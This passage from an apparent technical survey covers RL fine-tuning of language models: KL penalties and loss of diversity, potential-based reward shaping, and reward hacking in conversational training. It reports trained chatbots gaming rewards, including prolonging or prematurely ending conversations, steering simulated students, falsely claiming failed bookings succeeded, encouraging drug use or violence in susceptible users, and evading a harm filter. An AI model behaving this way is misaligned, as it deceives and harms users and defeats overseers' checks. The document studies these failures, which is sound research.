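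The odds formula shows how a narrow majority of human judges could produce such a loss. If 55% of judges prefer replies that take one side of an argument, a reward model that fits their choices with the standard logistic formula scores that side about 0.2 higher. At a beta of 0.02, this difference multiplies that side's odds by about 23,000.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, distinguish between models that give a narrow range of replies by default and models that can't give other replies when prompted. A chatbot that usually suggests recipes with meat may be acceptable if it suggests vegan ones when a user mentions being vegan. They trained models towards one side of six cultural values, such as individualism over collectivism, and then told the models to answer from the other side. The models became worse at this with more training and with a weaker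 KL penalty. When they failed on multiple-choice questions, they gave the trained side's answer whichever side the prompt requested.

Most of these failures were not refusals. The models had also become worse at identifying which answer matched the requested view. Training them further on only this identification task restored much of their ability to switch views and left their default answers mostly unchanged. The original training was deliberately one-sided, so the effect may not be as large in ordinary chat models, but the result suggests testing both how varied a model's default answers are and whether it can still change them on request.

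### Adjusting the reward

The odds formula also suggests a repair, which is to raise the reward of good replies that the reference seldom gives. GX-Chen and colleagues choose a quality threshold and an anchor $z$, the good reply that the reference favours most. Every reply $y$ above the threshold then receives the reward

$$\bar{r}(y) = r(z) + \beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

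If the walk and the museum both have a reward of 1 and beta is 0.05, the adjustment adds 0.11 to the museum's reward, and the two become equally probable. In the task of choosing 1 or 2, the model learned to give both numbers about equally often in many runs with this adjustment.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts with a learned reward model. The adjustment was added to RLOO, an algorithm similar to GRPO, and a separate reward model scored the results:

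| Training method | Separate reward | Distinct kinds of reply | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.413 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.497 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.514 | 0.192 |
| Adjusted reward, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.543 | 0.186 |
| Adjusted reward, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.568 | 0.193 |

The standard errors for the number of distinct kinds of reply are about 0.25, and only the gain with forward KL is clearly larger than that. Variety of meaning did not recover. One reason may be that the method equalises the probabilities of individual texts, so an idea with a thousand possible wordings gets a thousand times the probability of an idea with one.

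The adjustment also has a drawback when the reward is flawed. Among replies above the threshold, it exactly cancels the penalty's bias toward text that is likely under the reference, so a strange reply that the reward model overrates would become as probable as a good one. The higher scores from the separate reward model suggest that this did not happen on a large scale here.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability. The target probabilities are then proportional to reward, so if there were only two outcomes, with rewards of 1 and 2, their targets would be one third and two thirds. A KL penalty can still keep the policy near the reference policy, but it is no longer needed to prevent collapse.

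### Matching a distribution and choosing varied examples

Other methods train the policy towards an explicit target distribution. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) use the filtered model as the target, with a family of divergences that runs from reverse to forward KL. Moving towards forward KL makes each attempt less reliable but produces a wider range of solutions. On a theorem-proving benchmark, their method solved a wider range of problems over many attempts than any earlier method in the comparison.

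Li and colleagues build a target from each group of sampled replies, giving higher-scoring replies more probability without excluding the rest. Their method averaged 44.5% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for GRPO. It also improved solution quality on hard optimisation problems from 40.1% to 43.9% of a reference standard. These results are only indirect evidence of greater diversity, because they measure quality and the trained policy's token choices were less random than GRPO's.

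Researchers can instead change which examples the model learns from in preference training. Standard DPO often contrasts the highest-scoring reply with the lowest. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the most unusual of the good replies with the most typical of the bad ones. It keeps the usual pull towards the reference model, with a beta of 0.1.

"Diverse Preference Optimization" started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which chose the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time when asked to invent a random person. The paper's method made the names, cities and occupations up to 45.6% more diverse than DPO did when both trained on fresh samples. In a task that asked for five keywords for a story, diversity rose by 74.6% with similar win rates. Both tasks have short outputs whose variety is easy to count, unlike an ordinary conversation.

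Much of the loss of diversity occurs in supervised fine-tuning, so Dang and colleagues average the parameters of an early and a late checkpoint from that stage. In mathematics, the averaged model was more accurate than the late checkpoint on single attempts and more likely to solve a problem within many attempts. Reinforcement learning from the averaged model also reached higher accuracy with less data.

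For questions on which people reasonably disagree, Dierking and colleagues' method requires developers to specify how often each view should appear. A language model labels the view in each reply, and training maximises the KL-penalised reward while keeping the mix of views close to the specified one. In theory, this changes only how often each view appears, and the relative probabilities of replies that express the same view stay as they would be under ordinary training. In their experiments, the method raised the reward on one value while moving the mix of views on another value closer to its target.

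## When does an added reward leave the best policy unchanged?

An added reward leaves the best policy unchanged if it equals the change in a score assigned to each state and that score is zero when the episode ends. Later decreases in the score cancel any added reward the policy gets for reaching a higher-scoring state, so the added reward alone cannot make one behaviour better than another. Such a reward may still do little to speed up training, and it cannot fix a flawed main reward.

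### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

Suppose the bonus is 0.1 points for each metre the bicycle moves closer to a distant goal. Riding in a circle with a radius of 20 metres brings it 40 metres closer and then takes it 40 metres back. Each lap earns 4 points, so the agent can keep earning points without ever arriving. If the agent also lost 0.1 points for each metre it moved away from the goal, a lap would earn nothing.

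Language models that write reward functions make the same mistake. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku write rewards for agents in small grid worlds. In one world, the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One function Haiku wrote gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles collecting it and succeeded about 5% of the time.

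Bonuses without a guarantee can still help a lot. In the same world, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time with no added reward and 100% of the time with bonuses that people designed and tuned. But in another world, where the agent had to avoid lava, Haiku's first attempts at designing bonuses lowered the success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%.

### The theorem

Ng and colleagues proved that one family of added rewards is safe in every task. Choose any function $\Phi$, called the potential, that gives each state a number. Whenever the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, add

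$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. By the theorem, a policy is optimal with this addition if and only if it is optimal without it. This holds even if the potential assigns high values to bad states. Nearly optimal policies also remain nearly optimal.

Ng and colleagues also showed that this form is necessary unless more is known about the task. Any other added reward, except a rescaling of the main reward, can make a worse policy optimal in some task.

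The proof for a conversation takes a few lines. Let $s_0$ be the state after the user's opening message and $s_t$ the state after $t$ turns. Over three turns, the discounted additions sum to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The potentials of $s_1$ and $s_2$ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Over $T$ turns, the same cancellation leaves

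$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The policy can't influence $\Phi(s_0)$, because the opening message comes before its first reply. If $\Phi(s_T)$ is zero, every conversation with that opening receives the same total added reward, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the ranking of all policies stays the same. This holds even if the user's messages are unpredictable, because the terms cancel within each conversation.

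### The potential at the end

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed how a nonzero final potential can change the best policy. In his example, an agent chooses between two final states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. Entering the first gives a shaped reward of $100 + 10\gamma$, and entering the second gives $1000\gamma$. The state with no reward of its own therefore becomes the better choice whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.10. A chatbot would face a similar choice if the potential measured the user's mood and a cheerful goodbye scored much higher than a solved problem.

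The remedy is to set the potential of the final state to zero. The shaping reward on the last turn is then $-\Phi(s_{T-1})$, which cancels the potential left over from earlier turns. Omitting the shaping reward on the last turn isn't enough, because the total shaping reward would still depend on $\Phi(s_{T-1})$. The rule also applies when a trainer cuts a conversation off after a maximum number of turns, since the state at the cut-off is the final one.

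### The KL-regularised optimum

Training with a KL penalty usually counts the reward for a whole reply or conversation without discounting, so $\gamma$ is 1. If the final potential is zero, shaping adds $-\Phi(x)$ to the reward of every reply to the prompt $x$. The objective becomes $J(\pi) - \Phi(x)$, which has its maximum at the same policy. The formula for the best policy gives the same result:

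$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\Phi(x)}{\beta}\right)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y')-\Phi(x)}{\beta}\right)} = \pi^*(y \mid x).$$

The factor $\exp(-\Phi(x)/\beta)$ appears in every term of the numerator and denominator, so it cancels for any $\beta$. For single replies, no other kind of bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, because giving one reply a higher total bonus than another changes their relative odds under that policy.

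Chu (2026), in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, overlooks the condition on the final potential. The method adds a learned bonus for each reply, written as a sum of changes in potential from token to token. Chu argues that the policy cannot affect this sum because it depends only on the first and last states, but the last state is the finished reply, which the policy writes. The sum also lacks the discount weights needed for the intermediate potentials to cancel when $\gamma$ is below 1.

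With no discount and a zero final potential, Chu's bonus would be the same for every reply to a prompt. But Chu trains the bonus to separate preferred replies from rejected ones, so it works more like a second reward model. The method raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 84.3% with ordinary GRPO to 90.8%. That gain probably comes from a changed objective, since a bonus that left the objective unchanged could not be higher for one finished reply than for another.

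### Why the KL penalty is not potential-based shaping

Developers add the KL penalty to change the best policy, whereas potential-based shaping is meant to leave it unchanged. The two look similar because trainers often subtract the penalty token by token, and each token's penalty could be treated as a change in a potential equal to the running total of the log-ratios. But at the end of a reply this total equals the reply's whole log-ratio, which is rarely zero and differs between replies, so the penalty can change which policy is best. Setting the final total to zero would cancel the entire penalty at the last token, leaving nothing to hold the policy near the reference. The log-ratio also depends on the policy's current probabilities, while a potential depends only on the state.

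### Paying for a user model's accuracy

Suppose developers want a chatbot to learn what kind of user it is talking to. A separate user model guesses the user's type after each turn, and the developers calibrate its accuracy so that a blind guess scores 0. The score is 0 before the first turn, 0.3 after it, and 0.4 from the second turn on. With $\gamma$ equal to 1, three ways of paying for this accuracy give these totals:

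| What the bonus pays for | Over three turns | Over ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| The level after each turn | 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.1 | 0.3 + 9 × 0.4 = 3.9 |
| The change at each turn | 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The change, with a final potential of zero | 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0 | 0 |

Using the level as the added reward encourages the chatbot to prolong the conversation, because the chatbot receives 0.4 for each turn after the first, even when the user model learns nothing new.

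Rewarding the change in accuracy removes that incentive but still alters the best policy, because the rewards add up to the final accuracy. A chatbot that questions its user earns 0.4 more than one that answers a simple request at once and leaves the user model no better than guessing. At a beta of 0.05, this difference multiplies the odds of the questioning conversation by about 3,000. Developers may want this effect if personalisation is a goal in its own right, but personalisation is then part of the main reward.

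With a final potential of zero, the last turn subtracts the 0.4, so both conversations receive a total of 0. If the user model had started at 0.2, both would receive −0.2.

The discount used to compute the bonus must match the discount used to sum the rewards. If the trainer computes each change with a $\gamma$ of 0.9 but sums the rewards without discounting, the totals in the last row become −0.07 and −0.35, so the bonus favours the shorter conversation.

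The user model can improve during training without breaking the guarantee. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) cites an earlier proof that the potential can change over time. But the added rewards cancel only if the trainer subtracts the same number on leaving a state that it added on entering it. If the user model changes between those two calculations, the difference stays in the total.

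### Learning speed

The theorem is about the best policy, but a training run may end long before reaching it. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, therefore separate whether shaping preserves the best policy from whether it speeds up learning. They use a language model's estimate of progress as the potential and argue that bad estimates can slow learning but can't change the best policy. In a test with three states, the best policy stayed the same under four potentials, the largest up to 20 times the size of the main reward. The test had only one final state, so it couldn't reveal the problem that Grześ found with two.

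In some training methods, shaping that preserves the best policy has no effect. If shaping adds the same constant to the reward of every conversation in a group, the usual form of GRPO removes it by subtracting the group's average, so the updates are identical to those without shaping.

Shaping can help when the trainer credits each turn with the rewards that follow it. With $\gamma$ at 1, the shaping rewards from turn $t+1$ onwards sum to $-\Phi(s_t)$, which the policy's next reply cannot change. This leaves the average update unchanged but can make individual updates less noisy. If the potential is the estimated chance of success and stands at 0.8, a success worth 1 counts as 0.2 and a failure as −0.8. Crediting each turn only with its own shaping reward gives quicker feedback but may change the best policy, because the deduction at the end is not counted against the turns that received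 the bonus.

Ng and colleagues suggest making the potential approximate the highest total reward the agent can still get from each state. Even a perfect potential of this kind may not be enough for the agent to learn quickly. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave one to an agent crossing a 25-by-25 grid. The agent learned by estimating each action's value. It learned quickly when all the estimates started at 0, but when they started at −1 or 1, it had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps.

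With this potential, the best action earns a shaped reward of 0 and every other action earns less. An agent whose value estimates start at −1 may try a mediocre action, raise its estimate for that action, and keep choosing it. If the estimates start at 1, the agent lowers its estimate for each action it tries, so it ends up trying them all. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, had proved that shaping produces the same updates as adding the potential to the starting estimates, which explains why the effect of shaping depends on those estimates.

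Discounting can also make shaping give a negative reward for progress. At a $\gamma$ of 0.9, raising the potential from 0.40 to 0.44 gives a shaping reward of $0.9 \times 0.44 - 0.40$, or −0.004. Müller and Kudenko show that some small improvements always get a negative reward when the potential is positive and varies continuously. In tests on a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that rewarding improvement instead of the level sped up learning only marginally, although the results depended less on the size of the bonus.

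### Exploration

An added reward can also draw the agent away from the behaviour it needs to discover. Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, studied this in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. Their baseline agent, which received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, succeeded 100% of the time. When they added a reward from a model that estimated whether the agent was following written instructions, the success rate fell to 16.7%.

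To find the cause, they replaced the model with exact rules. Rewarding only instructions carried out completely and in order kept the success rate at 100%. Giving half the reward for partial matches lowered it to 73.3%, and rewarding instructions carried out in any order lowered it to 16.7%. In the last case, the agent kept trying to carry out the final instruction, which was to walk left to the door, without first fetching the key that opened it.

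Huang and colleagues describe the instruction reward as potential-based and attribute the failures to slow learning. But any bonus can be written as the change in a running total, and the best policy is guaranteed to stay the same only if that total also returns to zero at the end. Their settings kept the instruction reward between 0 and 1, so once the total rose, it could not return to zero. The bonus may therefore have changed which behaviour was best as well as slowing learning.

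### A flawed main reward

Müller and Kudenko point out that with potential-based shaping, the incentive to reach the goal must come from the main reward. In their 2026 method, a model that compares images supplies the potential, which they keep below 0.9 because the main reward for reaching the goal is 1. The potential drops to zero at the goal, so the total reward for the final step is still at least 0.1. If the potential just before the goal were 2, that total would be −1. The best policy would be the same, but an agent early in training might learn to avoid finishing.

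In that method, wrong comparisons slow learning but don't change the best policy, so Müller and Kudenko could use a small model that needs little compute. The same protection would apply if a chatbot steered its users into predictable answers to raise the user model's accuracy. If the final potential is zero, the added reward on the last turn would cancel the gain.

Mistakes in the main reward can still change the best policy. If a reward model gives flattery 1 point and an honest answer 0.5, the shaped rewards also differ by 0.5, so flattery remains the better choice. A potential that accurately predicts the reward model's scores may even help the policy learn to flatter sooner.

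## What goes wrong when a model is rewarded for how it converses?

A model rewarded for how it converses often learns a shortcut to the reward, such as asking a question at every turn, prolonging the conversation or telling users what they want to hear. The worst examples come from experiments with simulated users, whose reactions are generated by a model. Fewer experiments have involved people, and the problems in those were milder. In the largest experiment with people, a chatbot learned to say goodbye too often because users tend to reward farewells.

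### Hand-made rewards

Early neural chatbots often gave dull replies such as "I don't know", and two copies talking to each other soon went round in circles. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, tried to fix this with three rewards that a program could calculate. The ease reward was higher when a reply was unlikely to provoke any of eight dull responses. The novelty reward was lower when a reply resembled the same speaker's previous turn. The coherence reward was higher when the original model gave the reply a high probability in context, and when the previous message was easy to predict from the reply. The total was

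$$r = 0.25\,r_{\text{ease}} + 0.25\,r_{\text{novelty}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{coherence}}.$$

The coherence reward includes the reply's average log-probability under the original model, which is also one of the two terms in a KL penalty. The reward lacks the penalty's other term, which favours varied output.

Two copies of the chatbot practised by talking to each other for up to five turns. Human judges then compared the trained chatbot with an earlier one. They preferred the trained chatbot's simulated conversations 72% of the time and the earlier chatbot's 12% of the time. For single replies, they preferred the trained chatbot 40% of the time and the earlier one 36%. The judges read text rather than talking to the chatbots themselves.

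The novelty reward compared only consecutive turns by the same speaker, so it did little to penalize longer loops. In one dialogue, the two copies kept asking each other's name and age and answering "Daniel" and "Twelve", but neither copy said the same thing twice in a row. Li and colleagues thought this loop occurred because the model could use only the previous two turns as history.

Three years later, Jaques and colleagues combined seven rewards, with weights between 0.12 and 0.16. Five were based on the person's reactions: the sentiment of their messages, whether it improved, how many words they typed, how often they typed "ha", and how long the conversation lasted. The other two scored the chatbot's text. One rewarded similarity in meaning to the person's message, and the other gave half a point for a question word and half a point for a question mark.

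The chatbot was trained offline, so it learned from a fixed set of past conversations and could not try anything new. The set contained 14,232 pairs of messages and replies, collected with more than 40 earlier chatbots. Offline training makes exploitation more likely because the algorithm estimates the future reward of each possible token and favours the highest estimates. These are often errors about text that the data hardly covers, and there are no new conversations to correct them.

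Without a KL penalty, one chatbot asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?" The chatbots trained with the penalty kept to realistic language and became more polite and cheerful. Their higher total ratings came partly from fluency, which people rated at 3.2 to 3.7 out of 7 with the penalty and 1.9 to 2.5 without it. People rated overall quality low in both groups, at 2.3 to 2.6 with the penalty and 1.6 to 1.9 without it.

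Jaques and colleagues also trained penalised chatbots on one reward at a time. The sentiment reward produced the highest total rating, 15.4 out of 35, followed by the rewards for questions (14.7), conversation length (13.6), laughter (13.0) and similarity in meaning (12.4). The margins of error were about 1.4 to 1.8 points either way, so the order is uncertain. Still, the question reward did well, although the unpenalised chatbot had exploited it badly.

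Some of these chatbots did not get the reactions they were rewarded for. The one trained to make people type more was not the best at it, and the one trained for laughter mainly became supportive and cheerful. The researchers suspect that the data contained too few examples of how to get these reactions.

### A reward for learning about the user

*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* tested a reward for finding out what kind of person the model is talking to. The model played a teacher, and a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2B played students who each preferred either stories or hands-on activities. Another Gemma 2B scored the finished lesson without considering the student's preference. After each turn, a fixed Gemma 7B classifier estimated the probability of each preference. The teacher received a bonus based on these estimates, multiplied by 9 to balance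 it against the main reward.

Let $p_t(u^*)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the student's true type after turn $t$, and let $n$ be the number of types. The entropy $H_t$ measures how uncertain the classifier is. Each of three measures can supply a bonus for its level after every turn or for its change during the turn:

| Measure | Level | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | $p_{t+1}(u^*) - 1/n$ | $p_{t+1}(u^*) - p_t(u^*)$ |
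| Log-accuracy | $\log p_{t+1}(u^*) + \log n$ | $\log p_{t+1}(u^*) - \log p_t(u^*)$ |
| Certainty | $\log n - H_{t+1}$ | $H_t - H_{t+1}$ |

All three levels are zero when the classifier gives every type the same probability. With two types, a probability of 0.8 for the true type gives an accuracy of 0.3, a log-accuracy of 0.47 and a certainty of 0.19. If the classifier instead gives 0.8 to the wrong type, accuracy falls to −0.3 and log-accuracy to −0.92, but certainty is still 0.19.

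The researchers printed the formula for the change in certainty with its sign reversed, which would reward growing uncertainty. They reported no results for this bonus, but they tested another, information gain, which is the KL divergence between the classifier's new and old estimates. Information gain rewards any large change in the estimates, including one towards the wrong type.

Gemini 1.5 Pro compared pairs of lessons. One question was which lesson adapted better to the student's preference, and a separate question was which was the better lesson overall. These are the win rates against a teacher trained without a bonus:

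| Bonus | Adapting, all students | Adapting, story students | Adapting, hands-on students | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | 75.25% | 94% | 56.5% | 40.25% |
| Change in log-accuracy | 74% | 94.5% | 53.5% | 57.5% |
| Level of accuracy | 63% | 66.5% | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| Information gain | 74% | 66.5% | 81.5% | 33% |
| Level of certainty | 48.25% | 0.5% | 96% | 64.75% |

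The change in log-accuracy was the only bonus that improved both adaptation and quality. A teacher rewarded for the change in accuracy learned to ask about the student's preference in its first turn, while the teacher without a bonus found out mainly when students happened to mention it.

No people took part in these tests. The researchers also built a second task, in which an adviser recommends exercise to simulated users with 20 personal attributes. Their main result for this task is that a scripted adviser, which chose its questions based on the user's earlier answers, succeeded 88% of the time. This shows that the task can be solved, but not that the bonus helps a model learn it.

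### Longer lessons and steered students

Rewarding the level of accuracy made lessons longer as training went on. With a weight of 9, each additional turn earns up to 4.5 points even if the teacher learns nothing new. The teacher rewarded for the change in log-accuracy did not learn to prolong its lessons.

The researchers attribute the lower quality to the extra length, and Gemini did rate lessons from the teacher trained on the change in log-accuracy above those from the teacher trained on the level of accuracy 81.25% of the time. But the teacher trained on the change in accuracy lost to the teacher without a bonus in about 60% of quality comparisons, so length cannot explain the whole loss.

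Rewarding certainty caused a different failure. In a sample lesson, the student says they love stories and games. The teacher replies, "I actually prefer hands-on learning too", and proposes experiments. The student goes along and soon claims to learn best by doing. The classifier can then become confident that the student prefers hands-on activities, which earns the teacher the same bonus as a correct answer would.

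The teacher may have treated every student as a hands-on learner because that is easier than finding out who is one. Its win rates of 96% for hands-on students and 0.5% for the others fit this explanation. Averaged over both types, its adaptation looks about as good as that of a teacher trained without a bonus. It also had the highest win rate for quality, since the quality question did not mention the student's preference. A developer who saw only those two averages might have chosen this teacher, even though it ignored the preferences of half its students.

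The main reward probably contributed, because it didn't account for the student's preference either, and the researchers noticed similar behaviour in the teacher without a bonus. The simulated student was also easy to steer because it abandoned its assigned preference after one suggestion. A real student might have objected, or given in politely and learned less.

### Did the bonus leave the best policy unchanged?

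The researchers argue that rewarding a change cannot alter the best policy, citing a theorem that extends potential-based shaping to tasks with hidden information. As the previous section explained, this holds for a finite conversation only if the potential is zero at the end. The paper states the theorem for rewards that continue forever, where discounting shrinks the weight of the final potential to zero. But a lesson ends after a limited number of turns, and the paper does not describe deducting the final potential.

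Without discounting, the bonus therefore rewards the teacher for the classifier's final belief. If the classifier starts at 0.5, a lesson that reveals the student's preference earns up to 4.5 more than one that leaves it at 0.5. For log-accuracy, the difference is up to about 6.2.

Discounting doesn't restore the guarantee, because the bonus formulas leave out the discount factor. At a discount of 0.9, revealing the preference in the first turn earns 4.5, but revealing it in the fifth earns only about 3.0.

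The results are what we would expect if the bonus changed the objective. The researchers say that optimising the main reward alone harms personalisation, whereas teachers trained with the bonus won about three quarters of the comparisons on adaptation. A bonus that left the best policy unchanged could have produced this gain only while training was still far from that policy. Repeating the experiment with the final belief subtracted from the reward at the end would show how much of the gain depends on rewarding that belief.

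### Rewards from simulated emotions

Rewards for emotional support can also measure the user's state when they should measure how much a reply changes it. *MICA* represents a simulated user's unmet needs as a distance from zero. If the reward depends on this distance, a poor reply to a nearly contented user can earn more than an excellent reply to a distressed one. *MICA* therefore rewards the reduction in distance at each turn. This credits the turn that brought the improvement, but the distance is still a model's estimate of how the simulated user feels.

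In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a simulated user's emotion score at the end of the conversation as the reward. The user was an AI model with a persona and a hidden intention that updated the score, out of 100, after every reply. Conversations lasted at most ten turns. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score from 13.3 to 79.2 on emotional conversations and from 37.8 to 62.1 on everyday chat.

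The policy was trained and evaluated with the same kind of simulated user, so the evaluation could not show whether it had learned to comfort people or to get high scores from the simulator. One result suggests that high scores were fairly easy to get. Wang and colleagues found that models trained without a written reasoning step tended towards generic reassurance such as "I'm here for you", yet such a model still scored 61.7.

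*Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026), a later study, includes a conversation in which the model trained with *RLVER* agreed with a user's hostile view of a conflict. This validated the complaint but made the conflict worse, and the simulated emotion score fell to 10. The untrained model ended at 45 and the study's own model at 98. This single conversation was chosen to illustrate a competing method, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

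*Echo-N1* (2025) trained reward models for a companion chatbot on human preferences about empathy. One, with 72 billion parameters, chose the preferred reply 98% of the time on test data, but using it as the reward made replies grow to the maximum length within a few steps. It had learned to favour length whatever the content, because the preferred replies in its training data were usually longer. A 32-billion-parameter judge that reasoned in writing was only 93.3% accurate on the same test, but training with it was stable.

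The team had a similar experience with a reward for sounding human. A judge that saw only the reply was 90.8% accurate, yet the policy learned to write natural-sounding text that didn't fit the logic of the conversation. A judge that also saw the conversation was slightly less accurate, at 89.5%, and recognised only 31.3% of a set of strange outputs from an earlier reward-hacking policy, compared with 90.6% for the first judge. But it worked better in training. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test was a poor guide to how well it would hold up when a policy was trained to maximise its score.

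Longer simulated conversations do not remove the problem, as Baldo and colleagues found when their counselling model kept its bad habits in multi-turn training.

### Rewards from simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a thumbs-up from the user as the reward. The conversations were about personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics. In most of these settings, another copy of the same model supplied the user's feedback. Each round of training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

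Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the original model had been trained for safety and behaved well in almost all cases. In the booking task, where the tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In conversations about personal problems, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted encouragement.

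In the most worrying experiment, only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and treated everyone else properly. Rarity offers so little protection because the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty applies separately to each prompt. The best reply to a susceptible user is therefore the same whether such users make up 2% or 100% of the population. Monitoring the average divergence would not help much either, because a policy that diverges by 20 nats with 2% of users and not at all with the rest has an average of only 0.4 nats.

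Williams and colleagues tried two fixes. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data, hardly reduced harmful behavior but improved the model's scores on public safety tests. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, and it stopped the lies about bookings. But the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by mentioning bad weather at their destination, a tactic the filter was less likely to catch. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change even in the most harmful models.

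The researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble and designed the users' feedback, and they describe the setting about risky decisions as unrealistic. The experiment therefore shows what training can do when feedback is exploitable, but not how often real people give such feedback. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, and attempts to train on conversations of up to ten turns were too unstable to produce more harm.

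### Tests with people

Gains from training with simulated users may not carry over to real ones. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained several copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was an AI model told to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on messages that people wrote to chatbots. Language-model judges scored each conversation of up to five turns, and 283 people then compared the resulting assistants.

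The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator earned higher rewards in training, but people preferred it to the original only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the original 58.1% of the time. Suh and colleagues attribute the difference to role-played users being too cooperative and predictable. On a benchmark of real requests, using a larger simulator brought a clear improvement only when the simulator was fine-tuned.

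*LOGIGEN* (2026) describes a similar effect in agents that use software tools. An agent trained with a simulated user whose replies had little randomness earned higher rewards in training than one trained with a more varied user, but it did worse when GPT-4.1 played the user.

The largest experiment with real users took place at Meta. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a heart, which users of the company's chatbot gave to about 0.1% of messages. They combined this reward with others for helpfulness and safety, and included a KL penalty. Then they compared three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million prompts from real users:

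| Weight of the heart reward | Change in hearts received | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart when a conversation ends pleasantly, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. In one sample, the chatbot trained with the lower weight answered a greeting as if the conversation were over. With the higher weight, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This chatbot learned to end conversations early because its reward usually came at the end, while the teacher rewarded for accuracy at every turn had learned to keep its conversations going.

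Users did give more hearts, but the increase was small in absolute terms. The 28% rise, from a base of 0.1%, added about 28 hearts per 100,000 messages, while about 2,080 more messages per 100,000 contained "bye". The score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one. Safety scores fell too, partly because users seldom give hearts to refusals.

The KL penalty did not prevent the farewells. Raising the share of replies with "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8% requires a divergence of only about 0.02 nats from the version without the heart reward. Han and colleagues controlled the problem mainly by choosing a lower weight for the heart reward. They suggest counting this reward only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness, but did not test this.

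Conversation length, which Jaques and colleagues used as a sign of engagement, may be a more dangerous reward than hearts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chat histories of people who had often had very long conversations with chatbots. After either the person or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages, and after a chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, it was more than 50% longer. These are correlations, and the study did not train a chatbot on length. But if such messages keep people talking, a reward for length would encourage a chatbot to send more of them.

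## What happens when a model is rewarded for its own confidence?

A model rewarded for its own confidence often improves at first and then gets worse, sometimes ending below where it started. The reward makes the model's most likely answers even more likely, which helps when they are right but reinforces mistakes when they are wrong. The approach appeals to developers because it needs no human judges or known answers. Nearly all the evidence comes from reasoning tasks, mainly mathematics.

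### Five measures of confidence

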